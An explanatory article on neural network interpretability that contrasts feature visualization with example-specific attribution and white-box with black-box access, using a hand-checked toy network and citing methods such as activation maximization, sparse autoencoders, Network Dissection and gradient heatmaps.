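# Feature visualization and example-specific explanation: how the main kinds of neural network interpretation differ

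## The questions that interpretability methods answer

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a trained model computes and why it produces its outputs. Most of this work studies neural networks, because no programmer writes their rules. Instead, a training procedure sets the numbers inside the network. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, has 62 million of these numbers. Such a network may sort photographs very accurately while its owners have little idea how.

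High accuracy can also hide a bad rule. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) describe a classifier that recognized wolves by the snow in the background. An investigator could look for that snow by asking what sort of image raises the "wolf" output in general, or by taking one photograph that the network labelled "wolf" and asking which parts of it mattered. The investigator might have the network's files, or only a web page that accepts photographs and returns labels.

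Those two choices, what to explain and what access to rely on, separate most of the methods in the field and underlie its main disputes. Researchers disagree about whether a picture of what activates a neuron shows how the neuron behaves on ordinary photographs, whether an explanation of one decision matches what the network did, and whether examining a network's internals gives better answers than examining only its inputs and outputs.

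### Units, activations and gradients

A neural network is a function made up of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. The first layer takes in the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class. The softmax function then usually converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

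Researchers study channels and directions as well as single neurons. Image networks are mostly convolutional, meaning that the same small detector runs at every position in the picture, and all the copies of one detector form a channel. A direction is a weighted combination of several neurons. "Unit" is a convenient word for anything in the network whose response can be reduced to one number, including neurons, channels, directions and class outputs.

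The gradient of an output gives, for each input number, the rate at which the output would change if that number changed slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all these rates together by working backwards from the output. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the weights, but interpretability researchers hold the weights fixed and continue the calculation back to the input. This requires access to the weights but little computation. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that gradient methods need only one or a few passes through the network, whereas altering the inputs one at a time takes at least as many queries as there are inputs.

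A toy network, small enough to check by hand, makes this concrete. It has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x3)
- y = 2·h1 − h2

On the input (1, 1, 0), h1 is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h2 is ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, so y = 2 − 1 = 1. The input x2 feeds both hidden neurons, one of which raises y while the other lowers it. Real networks contain many such arrangements, which are a large part of why they are hard to explain.

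### What a method explains, and what it needs

Feature visualization answers questions about a part of a network, such as "What does h2 respond to?" in the toy network. It does this by synthesizing inputs that activate a unit strongly or by collecting real ones. A good answer to such a question holds for every input. An example-specific explanation answers a question about one output on one input, such as "Why is y equal to 1 on (1, 1, 0)?", and the answer may be quite different at (0, 1, 0). The explanation is usually an attribution, which gives each part of the input, or each internal unit, a share of the responsibility for the output. When the input is an image, researchers draw the shares over it as a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

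The other distinction is between white-box methods, which read or change weights, activations or gradients, and black-box methods, which only submit inputs and observe outputs. Someone who has the three equations can read h1 and h2 and calculate gradients, but someone who can only enter three numbers and read y does not know that h2 exists. Together, the two distinctions give four combinations.

| | Uses the internals (white-box) | Uses only inputs and outputs (black-box) |
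|---|---|---|
| Explains a part of the network in general | Activation maximization: follow the gradient to an image that activates a unit strongly | UNBOX: rewrite a text description until images of it score highly for a class |
| Explains one output on one input | Gradient heatmap: mark the pixels to which the score is most sensitive | Occlusion: cover parts of the image and watch the score change |

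*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses one white-box tool, the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, both to visualize a class and to explain a single photograph. To visualize a class, it starts with an image of zeros and repeatedly adjusts the pixels along the gradient until the score is high. To explain a photograph, it computes the gradient once, at that photograph, and shows its size at each pixel as a heatmap. The heatmap applies only to that photograph, whereas the paper notes that the class image "is not specific to any particular image".

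Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture was still visible, the top answer became "tennis ball". Repeating this requires only the ability to submit photographs and read the output probabilities.

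Much less work has tried to explain part of a network with query-only access. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods for describing a class needed weights, gradients, activations or a set of probe images. Its own method needs only the classifier's probabilities. An image generator turns a text prompt into a picture, and the classifier scores the picture for the target class. The program compares the score with a running average of past scores, to check for improvement, and with a fixed high score, to measure the remaining gap. It turns both comparisons into short written instructions, which one language model uses to criticize the prompt. A second language model rewrites the prompt, and the process repeats. The result is a ranked list of words and phrases that raise the probability of the class.

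In this cell, the investigator has no internal access, so the only part of the network they can study is an output. In the toy network, they can search for inputs that make y large but not for inputs that make h2 large, because h2 does not appear in the output.

### Where the distinctions come from

The division between explaining a network's parts and explaining its decisions took its present form in 2017, when *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described two main threads in the young field. Feature visualization generates examples to show what a network, or part of it, responds to. Attribution studies which part of a given example is responsible for the network's response.

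Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, make the same distinction in different terms. They define an interpretation as the translation of an abstract concept, such as a class, into something a person can look at, and an explanation as the collection of input features that contributed to a decision on a given example. They keep the two separate because making an interpretation more local does not turn it into an explanation. Activation maximization searches for an input x with a high class score. Adding a penalty, η·‖x − x0‖², keeps the search near a chosen photograph x0, and a larger η makes the result more local. But as η grows, the search simply returns x0, which is uninformative. An explanation has to address which features of x0 make it a good example of the class, rather than what a good example looks like.

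Most surveys use the terms "global" and "local" explanation instead. They largely agree that a local explanation accounts for a single prediction, but they define "global" differently. For Guidotti and colleagues, it means following the entire reasoning that leads to all the possible outcomes, and a picture of what activates one neuron falls far short of this. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) counts an understanding of what the neurons in an intermediate layer represent as global, so the same picture qualifies. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has a middle category, "semi-local", for characteristics that a class of samples shares. A picture of what activates the "dog" output seems to belong there, although Carnemolla and colleagues call their class descriptions global.

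Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues treat local and global as the ends of a continuum. This is a reasonable way to measure how many inputs an explanation covers, but it poorly describes the difference between a unit's picture and a heatmap, since Montavon and colleagues show that covering fewer inputs does not gradually turn the first into the second. The phrases "a part of the network" and "one output on one input" are clumsier than "global" and "local", but they are less likely to be misunderstood.

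Classifying methods by their access to a network's internals is older than deep learning. Researchers who extracted if-then rules from small networks distinguished "decompositional" methods, which work from the connections and weights, from "pedagogical" ones, which learn rules from the network's outputs. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) applied the terms black box and white box to image methods, classing occlusion as black box and methods that trace a response backwards through the layers as white box. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) defined white-box explanations as those that assume all the network's parameters are known and work directly on its structure. Black-box explanations assume no such knowledge and approximate the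 network from outside, as LIME and SHAP do by fitting a simple model to its outputs on altered inputs.

Auditors of AI systems need finer gradations than black box and white box. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, follow security research and software testing in adding a grey box between the two, for people who can see some internal information, such as activations or sampling probabilities, but not all of it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same three levels and puts log-probabilities in the grey one. Carnemolla and colleagues, by contrast, describe access to class probabilities as the strictest black-box condition. The difference comes partly from the type of model. A classifier's probabilities are its output, but a language model's visible output is text, and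 its provider may or may not also share the probabilities behind each word. Activations are internal in both types of model, so a method that reads them counts as white-box under a two-way split.

### Methods that cross the lines

What a method explains does not determine what access to the network it needs. Several surveys, including *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) and *Transparent AI* (2025), treat the two as separate ways of classifying methods. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) gives an example in which researchers collected a network's outputs for many inputs and trained a decision tree to reproduce them. The tree describes the behaviour of the whole network, which is more than a class output, but training it required no access to the network's internals.

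Many methods fit more than one category. XDream, described in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019), searches for images that strongly activate a single unit, using only the unit's response and no gradients. This suits neuroscience, where an experimenter can record a cell's response but can't compute its gradient. Although XDream is always gradient-free, it is a black-box method only when the unit is a class output, because reading a hidden neuron's activation requires access to the network's internals.

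Other methods involve both individual decisions and the network's parts. Zhang, Han and colleagues describe component attribution, which divides responsibility for one output among neurons, layers or larger pieces of the network instead of among pixels. It explains a single decision, but an answer such as "neuron 412 contributed most" is of little use until someone uses feature visualization to find out what neuron 412 responds to. Attribution tools can also support conclusions about more than one image. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues mention SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps from many inputs to find patterns in a network's behavior, and TCAV, which measures how sensitive a prediction such as "zebra" is to a concept such as stripes.

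### Three confusions of vocabulary

An example-specific explanation is about one input, while an example-based explanation, as Poché and colleagues define it, takes the form of a data point. The two properties are unrelated, so an explanation can have either or both. A heatmap is only example-specific, and a set of typical training photographs for each class is only example-based. The training photograph that did most to cause one particular misclassification is both. Poché and colleagues also count the synthetic images of feature visualization as examples, but leave them out of their survey because a program generates them.

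"White-box" can also describe a model rather than a method. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong and colleagues (2020) use it for models whose structure a person can read, such as decision trees and logistic regression, and they class neural networks as black-box models. By this definition, a network remains a black box even after its maker publishes every weight. Even the simple models may not always qualify as white boxes. Hong and colleagues observe that a transparent structure can grow too large to follow, and Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, argue that even linear regression is not easy to interpret.

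The same text can use "white box" in both senses. Du and colleagues describe methods that treat a network as a white box, meaning that its internals are accessible, but they also describe approximating a black-box model near one input with a "white-box model", meaning a readable one. LIME is therefore a black-box method that produces a white-box model. For post-hoc explanation, the relevant sense is access, because the investigator receives a finished network that nobody designed to be readable. The toy network is white-box in both senses, so it is useful for checking explanations against the truth.

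The phrase "feature visualization" has changed meaning. Zeiler and Fergus used it for pictures made by taking the nine images that most strongly activated a given channel and tracing each activation back to the pixels that produced it. Each picture depends on a particular photograph, so today it would be called an attribution. The set of nine still shows something about the channel in general. In one case the photographs appeared to have little in common, but the traced pictures showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background. Grün and colleagues later grouped occlusion maps, gradient heatmaps and synthesized images together as "feature visualization methods", and Olah and colleagues noted in 2017 that the literature had used the name for attribution. Carnemolla and colleagues still use the older meaning, listing feature visualization among the attribution methods that highlight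 regions of an input image.

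## Feature visualization, or finding what a part of the network responds to

A heatmap can show that a classifier relied on one corner of a photograph, but not whether it detected an ear, a patch of fur or a curved edge there. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) describes this as knowing the "where" of a decision without the "what". Researchers who start from the network's parts think they must first learn what the units detect, because otherwise an account of how those units produced an output is only a list of numbered neurons.

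In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) make an ambitious version of this case. They propose that a network consists of features, which are directions in a layer's activations that correspond to understandable properties of the input. They also propose that the weights between features form circuits, which a person can read as algorithms. A weight helps explain the network only if we know what the neurons it connects respond to. For example, a positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector helps explain how the network recognizes cars, and this explanation applies to every photograph. The authors acknowledge that many researchers doubt this picture and that some think networks rely mostly on texture.

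The argument depends on synthesizing images as well as finding them. A photograph that activates a neuron also contains many things that played no part in activating it. Olah and colleagues argue that everything in an optimized image is there because it made the neuron respond more strongly, so the image shows what causes the response. This is nearly right, and much of the technical work on feature visualization deals with the exceptions.

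### Activation maximization step by step

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the basic technique on networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. They had considered simply looking at the inputs that activated each unit most, but did not know how many to keep, what the inputs had in common or which part of each one mattered. So they dropped the restriction to existing inputs and searched the whole input space. In current notation, the search is for

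x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

where a(x) is the unit's activation on the image x, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Erhan and colleagues used no penalty, but held the overall size of x fixed, since otherwise the search might just make the pixels more extreme.

*How convolutional neural networks see the world* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) breaks the procedure into four steps. The program starts with random pixel values, uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the activation a with respect to each pixel value x, and changes the pixel values slightly along that gradient: x ← x + η·∂a/∂x, where η is the step size. It repeats the gradient calculation and the update until the image is stable.

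In the toy network from the previous section, the input (0.6, 0.7, 0.4) gives h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) = 0.3, with gradient (1, 1, 0). Steps of 0.1 along the gradient raise x1 and x2 until both reach their limit of 1, which gives the input (1, 1, 0.4) and h1 = 1. Any input of the form (1, 1, x3) gives the same h1. The 0.4 is left over from the random start and carries no information about h1, but someone looking only at the final "image" could not know that. Fel and colleagues deal with such leftovers by averaging the gradients over the whole search and making the parts of the image with small gradients transparent, which would hide x3 in this example.

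The output y = 2·h1 − h2, by contrast, has only one maximum. From the same start, its gradient is (2, 1, 1), and six steps lead to the maximum at (1, 1, 1), where y = 2. The image correctly shows that x3 matters to y, but not how. x3 raises y only by reducing h2 = ReLU(x2 − x3), which has a negative weight in y. Finding this out requires examining h2 and its weight, which is why Olah and colleagues want to study the connections as well as the units.

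Gradient ascent on h1 cannot move from a start at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), because h1 is zero everywhere nearby and so is its gradient. Maximizing the sum before the nonlinear function, as Erhan and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the gradient of that sum, x1 + x2 − 1, is (1, 1, 0) everywhere.

In a real network, the search may also end at different peaks depending on where it starts. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and were surprised to find that most led to roughly the same pattern. One unit's pattern also mostly did not activate the other units strongly. But when they moved from patches of 12 × 12 pixels to patches of 20 × 20, different starts no longer led to the same pattern. They suspected that the method had worked because the data were so simple. Modern classifiers take much larger images, so it is best to think of a single optimized picture as one peak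 among many.

### Choosing what to maximize

The target a(x) can be one neuron at one position, a whole channel, or an entire layer. *Feature Visualization* used channels for most of its images. The DeepDream objective maximizes the sum of the squared activations in a layer. The resulting images are ones the layer as a whole responds to strongly, but they reveal little about any particular unit.

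For a class, the researcher has to choose between the score before the softmax function, called the logit, and the probability after it. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, explain the difference by splitting up the softmax formula for class i:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(zᵢ) + Σ exp(zⱼ) over all other classes j)

A class's probability can rise because its own logit zᵢ rises or because the other logits fall. With logits of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is 0.88. Raising the dog logit to 4 or lowering the cat logit to −2 would each bring it to 0.98, but an image that only lowers the cat logit need not look any more like a dog.

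This is the standard reason for maximizing logits, and *Feature Visualization* also found that maximizing them gave better images. It offers a second possible reason: softmax may be harder to optimize through. Maximizing probabilities works well when a strong image generator keeps the results realistic, which matters for query-only methods such as UNBOX because they have no other target available.

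### Why the search produces noise

Without a penalty or constraint, activation maximization on a modern image classifier produces unrecognizable images of fine, high-contrast noise that activate the unit very strongly. These images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes, often invisible to people, that cause a network to misclassify them.

*Feature Visualization* attributes part of the noise to the network's architecture, though it says the cause is not fully understood. Many convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it, by moving a detector several pixels at a time or by pooling neighbouring activations. Backpropagation through these operations gives some pixels larger gradients than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern that the search then amplifies. Zhu and Cangelosi add that networks use fine patterns that people cannot recognize,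 so some of the noise may reflect what the network learned.

The noise is the image that activates the unit most, but it reveals little about what the unit detects in photographs, which is what researchers usually want to know. Every remedy adds an outside assumption about what images are like, so the final picture depends on that assumption as well as on the unit.

### The remedies and their risks

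**Frequency penalties** act on the noise directly. A common one is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. *SALVE* (2025), for example, maximizes a(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂·TV(x), where the first penalty discourages extreme pixel values and the second discourages abrupt changes. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) obtained more recognizable pictures by combining several such regularizers. But real edges are also abrupt changes, so these penalties suppress them too. Smoothing with a filter that preserves edges helps somewhat.

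In the toy network, a less obvious risk appears when the search for h1 includes a small penalty on ‖x‖². The search then ends at (1, 1, 0) from any start where h1 is active. The result looks cleaner because it keeps no trace of the random start, but it wrongly suggests that h1 responds more strongly when x3 is dark, because the penalty alone pushes x3 to 0.

**Transformation robustness** requires the image to activate the unit even after small random changes. The program shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step, so that it maximizes the average activation over many slightly different versions. This removes noise that depends on exact pixel positions. *Feature Visualization* shifted its images by up to 16 pixels, then scaled them by up to 5 percent, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and shifted them again.

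Some real features depend on exact positions too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a corner detector in a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and lets each patch exchange information with all the others. The detector responds only when the corner lines up with the patch grid, so random shifts would probably weaken it in a visualization. Random cropping and noise can also lower the activation a visualization reaches. When Fel and colleagues removed both from their own method, the class logit rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs.

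**Fourier parameterization** represents an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients of light to fine stripes. The program adjusts the strength and position of these waves instead of the pixels, and scales them so that a typical step changes broad shapes more than fine detail. It also separates the colours, which are strongly correlated in photographs. In principle the best possible image remains the same, but the search takes a different path and may reach a different local maximum.

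*Feature Visualization* reports much better images with this technique, but could not establish whether it only speeds up the search or also favours some images over others. The images kept improving with more steps, which suggests a speed effect. But the technique also reduced noise when used without the other remedies. If it does favour smooth images, a smooth image is weak evidence that the unit responds only to smooth patterns.

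**Learned priors** make the strongest assumption. A generator network, trained on real images, turns a short code into a picture, and the program searches for a code whose picture activates the unit. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* used this approach to make images that "look almost real". It is hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the generator. A unit that responds only to whiskers could yield an entire cat, because the generator has never learned to draw whiskers on their own. Fel and colleagues avoid learned priors for this reason.

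### Collecting real images instead

A researcher can also run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. This requires no gradients and produces no artifacts. The same run also reveals which photographs activate the unit moderately or not at all, whereas optimization normally produces a single extreme example.

To find out which part of a photograph a unit responded to, *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image, blurs it slightly, keeps the areas above a threshold, crops to the largest one and darkens the rest. This narrows down the location but can't distinguish between two properties in the same place, such as an ear's shape and its fur.

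The deeper problem is that inputs can be correlated in the data. Suppose that in the toy network's data x3 always equals x1, as snow might always accompany wolves. Every input that fully activates h1 is then (1, 1, 1), and anyone looking at these examples will conclude that h1 responds to x3. More data from the same source will not help. An unpenalized search reveals the mistake because the gradient for x3 is zero. Proponents say that optimization separates causes from correlates, and in this case they are right.

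Optimization can mislead in its own way by showing only one of the things a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. To check this, Olah and his co-authors optimized several images at once and added a diversity term that rewarded them for differing. For each image, they computed how strongly each pair of channels was active in the same places, which gives a description of its style regardless of layout. They then penalized the similarity between these descriptions:

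C = − Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b) over all pairs of images a ≠ b

where Gₐ is the table of channel pairs for image a. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. The photographs that activated it agreed, and included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

The diversity term also has drawbacks. Pushing the images to differ can add unrelated details, such as the stray eyes mentioned in *Feature Visualization*. The term also separates things less naturally than a dataset does. For a unit that responds to balls, the images did not divide cleanly into soccer balls, golf balls and tennis balls.

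Olah and colleagues conclude that optimized images and photographs should be used together. Optimized images show that a feature causes the unit to activate, while photographs test what the unit does in practice and whether a second kind of input also activates it. For their best-studied units, which detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1, they also drew artificial curves at many angles, rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and the next became active, and worked out the detection algorithm from the weights. They then set weights by hand to implement the same algorithm, and the result closely imitated the original detectors. Few units have been studied this closely, and most published pictures have far weaker support. Even a well-supported picture may not help people predict a unit's behaviour, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge research in which real images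 helped more than optimized ones.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

All these methods leave a person to look at pictures and decide what they have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated that judgement. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. Their method runs every image through the network and records each channel's activation at every position. For each channel it sets a threshold that only 0.5 percent of the activations exceed, and marks the regions above it. It then compares the marked regions with the labelled regions for each concept, using the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

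IoU = (shared area) / (combined area)

The channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a channel marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 420 and the two overlap in 20, the ratio is 20/500 = 0.04, even though 80 of the 100 pixels the channel marked are not part of a lamp. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the method is more trustworthy for comparing networks than for naming individual units. It also cannot name a concept that is missing from Broden.

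Human raters accepted 71 percent of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, but only 37 percent in the first. They accepted 91 percent of the descriptions written by other people in the last layer and 82 percent in the first. The method thus came closest to human labelling for objects and parts, and did much worse for the simple textures and colours of early layers.

Bau and colleagues also used their score to test whether single neurons are more meaningful than random directions. They randomly rotated the activations of one layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it and the network would classify exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. An earlier study had found no difference between neurons and random directions. *Feature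 Visualization* mostly supports Bau and colleagues, reporting that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons.

### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Neurons may be better than random directions, but many are still hard to describe. Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle property shared by all three, because the optimized images contain separate whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They call such units polysemantic. Polysemantic units are a serious obstacle to understanding circuits because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

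Their proposed explanation is superposition. A network may have more features to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons. If that is right, the natural units are directions, and the problem is finding them among infinitely many candidates.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main current answer. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations using only a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In the version that *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses, the calculation is

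z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec·z + b

where x is now the list of activations in a layer, not an image. The matrix W_enc gives each dictionary entry a score, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_dec then adds up the corresponding directions to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z is a new unit, usually called a feature.

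Suppose two neurons represent three things. Cars activate only neuron A, legs activate only neuron B, and cat faces activate both equally, so neuron A's activation alone doesn't show whether a photograph contains a car or a cat face. Now suppose an SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in its dictionary, scaled to the same length, and can use only one at a time. It will decode the activations (2, 0) as "car" and (2, 2) as "cat face", even if the photograph that produced (2, 2) actually contains a car and a leg. The method assumes that few features are active at once, and can go wrong when this is not the case.

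Early results on vision models favour SAE features over neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied SAEs to that network's early layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family of curve neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. They found the features more interpretable in every layer, although the middle layers remained difficult, with features for things like vanishing points and the space between two objects. People then annotated 6,600 features by hand. Showing the patch that activated a feature most, as well as the whole image, made a large difference, particularly in early layers.

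These features still describe an approximation of the network, since x̂ is never exactly x. The same work kept only SAEs that left less than 15 percent of the activations' variance unexplained. It also found no agreed way to choose the dictionary size or k, and different choices may divide the same activations differently.

All the earlier techniques also apply to units found by an SAE. *SALVE* maximizes SAE features the same way others maximize neurons. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends this to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. It picks one of those steps and optimizes the model's compressed version of an image, starting from an image the model generated while researchers artificially strengthened the feature. SAEs have had a larger role in language models, where there is no image to optimize.

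### Deeper networks and vision transformers

The recipe in *Feature Visualization* worked well on InceptionV1 but poorly on later, larger networks. Fel and colleagues applied it to every class of a vision transformer and found that the resulting images contained far more fine, high-frequency detail than photographs do, which had not happened with older networks such as VGG. They suspect that in very deep networks, high frequencies eventually appear in the images no matter how much the recipe boosts the low ones.

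Their own method, MACO, replaces the adjustable penalty with a fixed constraint. Each wave in an image has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). People recognize objects mainly from phase, so MACO sets all the magnitudes to their average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases. The image always has a natural balance of broad shapes and fine detail, and there is no λ to tune. For one deep network, a separate classifier assigned 90 percent of MACO's class images to the intended class, compared with 20 percent for the older recipe. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that if a unit responds to something with an unnatural balance of frequencies, such as a spurious texture, MACO can't show it properly.

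Zhu and Cangelosi used a Fourier method to visualize three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, and found the transformer's images more abstract and diffuse. At least some of that diffuseness probably comes from the method, although they attribute it to the way transformers combine information from the whole image. Fel and colleagues had already found that a very similar method breaks down on transformers, and the SAE work found sharply localized corner and curve detectors in transformers' early layers.

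*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches an image's activations to those of reference photographs instead of maximizing an activation. The references show either the class being visualized or patches that strongly activate the unit. For each channel in a few selected layers, the method sorts the activations from all positions, compares them with the sorted activations from the references, and changes the image to reduce the difference. Because sorting discards position, the image need not copy the layout of any photograph. Matching the sorted activations also discourages repetition, since an image tiled with eyes produces many more high activations in an "eye" channel than a photograph of one dog.

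This could make grass, for example, appear in the picture of a bird's beak because the reference photographs are full of it. For units inside the network, *VITAL* therefore weights each activation by its relevance to the target. It calculates relevance with an attribution method, a tool for explaining single decisions, which traces the target's activation back through the layers.

VITAL's images are much easier to recognize than MACO's. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, assigned 99.9 percent of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 29.4 percent of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognized 66.6 percent of VITAL's images, 12.9 percent of MACO's and 69.1 percent of real photographs. These scores are limited evidence that VITAL's images show what the network relies on, because the method starts with photographs of the class and produces an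 image that resembles them inside the network. We would expect high scores even if the network relied on something else in those photographs. MACO's low scores are also hard to reconcile with the good scores Fel and colleagues reported for it on a related network, which suggests that such comparisons depend heavily on implementation and settings.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that any single best image is the wrong goal. A maximum can be very unlike a typical input that activates the unit, particularly when the input has many dimensions. Collecting photographs above a threshold has the opposite problem, since most of them will lie just above it, while taking only the top few gives a handful of extreme cases. They propose describing how a unit would change the whole population of natural images. Among all populations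 with a given average activation, they choose the one closest to natural images, which turns out to have a simple form:

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·a(x))

Here p(x) is how common an image is in nature, and β controls how strongly the formula favours images that activate the unit.

For h1 in the toy network, suppose each input is either 0 or 1 and all eight combinations are equally common. With β = ln 3, the two inputs that activate h1, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), become three times as likely as each of the others and make up half the population. x3 is still 0 as often as 1, so the samples show that h1 does not depend on x3. A single image could not show this.

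Real images require an approximation of p, and Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model for this. At each denoising step, their program predicts the finished image, calculates which changes to it would raise the unit's activation, and nudges the process toward them. They tested the method on SAE-like features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. At similar activation levels, raters found its images clearer than those from MACO and from a method that searches for text prompts. Zhou and colleagues argue that many visual features have no good description in words, so a search through prompts can't reach them. If they're right, UNBOX's approach may not work well for hidden units even if someone could read their activations.

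The approach is slower than ordinary optimization and has the old problem of learned priors. Zhou and colleagues concede that a model of natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Görgün and colleagues consider diffusion models promising for photorealistic feature visualizations, but think more research is needed to keep the generator's artifacts from making the images less faithful to the network under study.

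## Explaining one decision from inside the network

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that a general picture of what an output responds to is of little use for understanding an input near the boundary between two classes. For such an input, people need to know which of its features counted for the output and which counted against it.

Explaining a single decision is clearly useful when the decision affects a person. A doctor who receives a network's severity grade for a retinal scan has to treat that particular patient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that seeing which part of the image led to the grade would help the doctor notice the network's weaknesses and compensate for them. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions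 by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also want experts to be able to verify a system's reasoning.

Engineers looking for the cause of an error also start from single outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Their method gave identical scores to several atoms in one molecule, even though these atoms were bonded to different neighbours. This led them to a flaw in the architecture, which made the network treat atoms of the same type alike if they had the same number of each type of bond.

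The argument for looking inside the network is that it computed the output from its activations and weights, and anyone with access can read them all. Ayyar and colleagues add that black-box methods can show that a network relied on the wrong region of an image, but not which layers or filters caused the mistake. This is true, but most white-box methods also produce a map of the input that doesn't identify the layers responsible. A computation involves millions of numbers, so every method has to reduce them to a few scores, and the methods disagree because they do so differently.

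### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

Simonyan and colleagues justified their gradient heatmap by comparison with a linear model. If a class score is S(I) = w·I + b, the size of a pixel's weight in w shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given photograph I₀ it behaves roughly as if it were:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

In a colour image, each pixel has three values in w, one for each colour channel, and the heatmap uses the one with the largest absolute value. A pixel is "important" if a small change to it would change the score a lot.

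To test whether such pixels lie on the object, Simonyan and colleagues entered a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. Their program took the brightest 5 percent of the heatmap as a sample of the object's colours and the darkest 30 percent as a sample of the background, then extended the object to similar-coloured areas. Its error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, which is good for a network trained only on image labels, not locations. The result shows that gradients tend to be large on the object, but the network may have used only part of the object, or something beside it.

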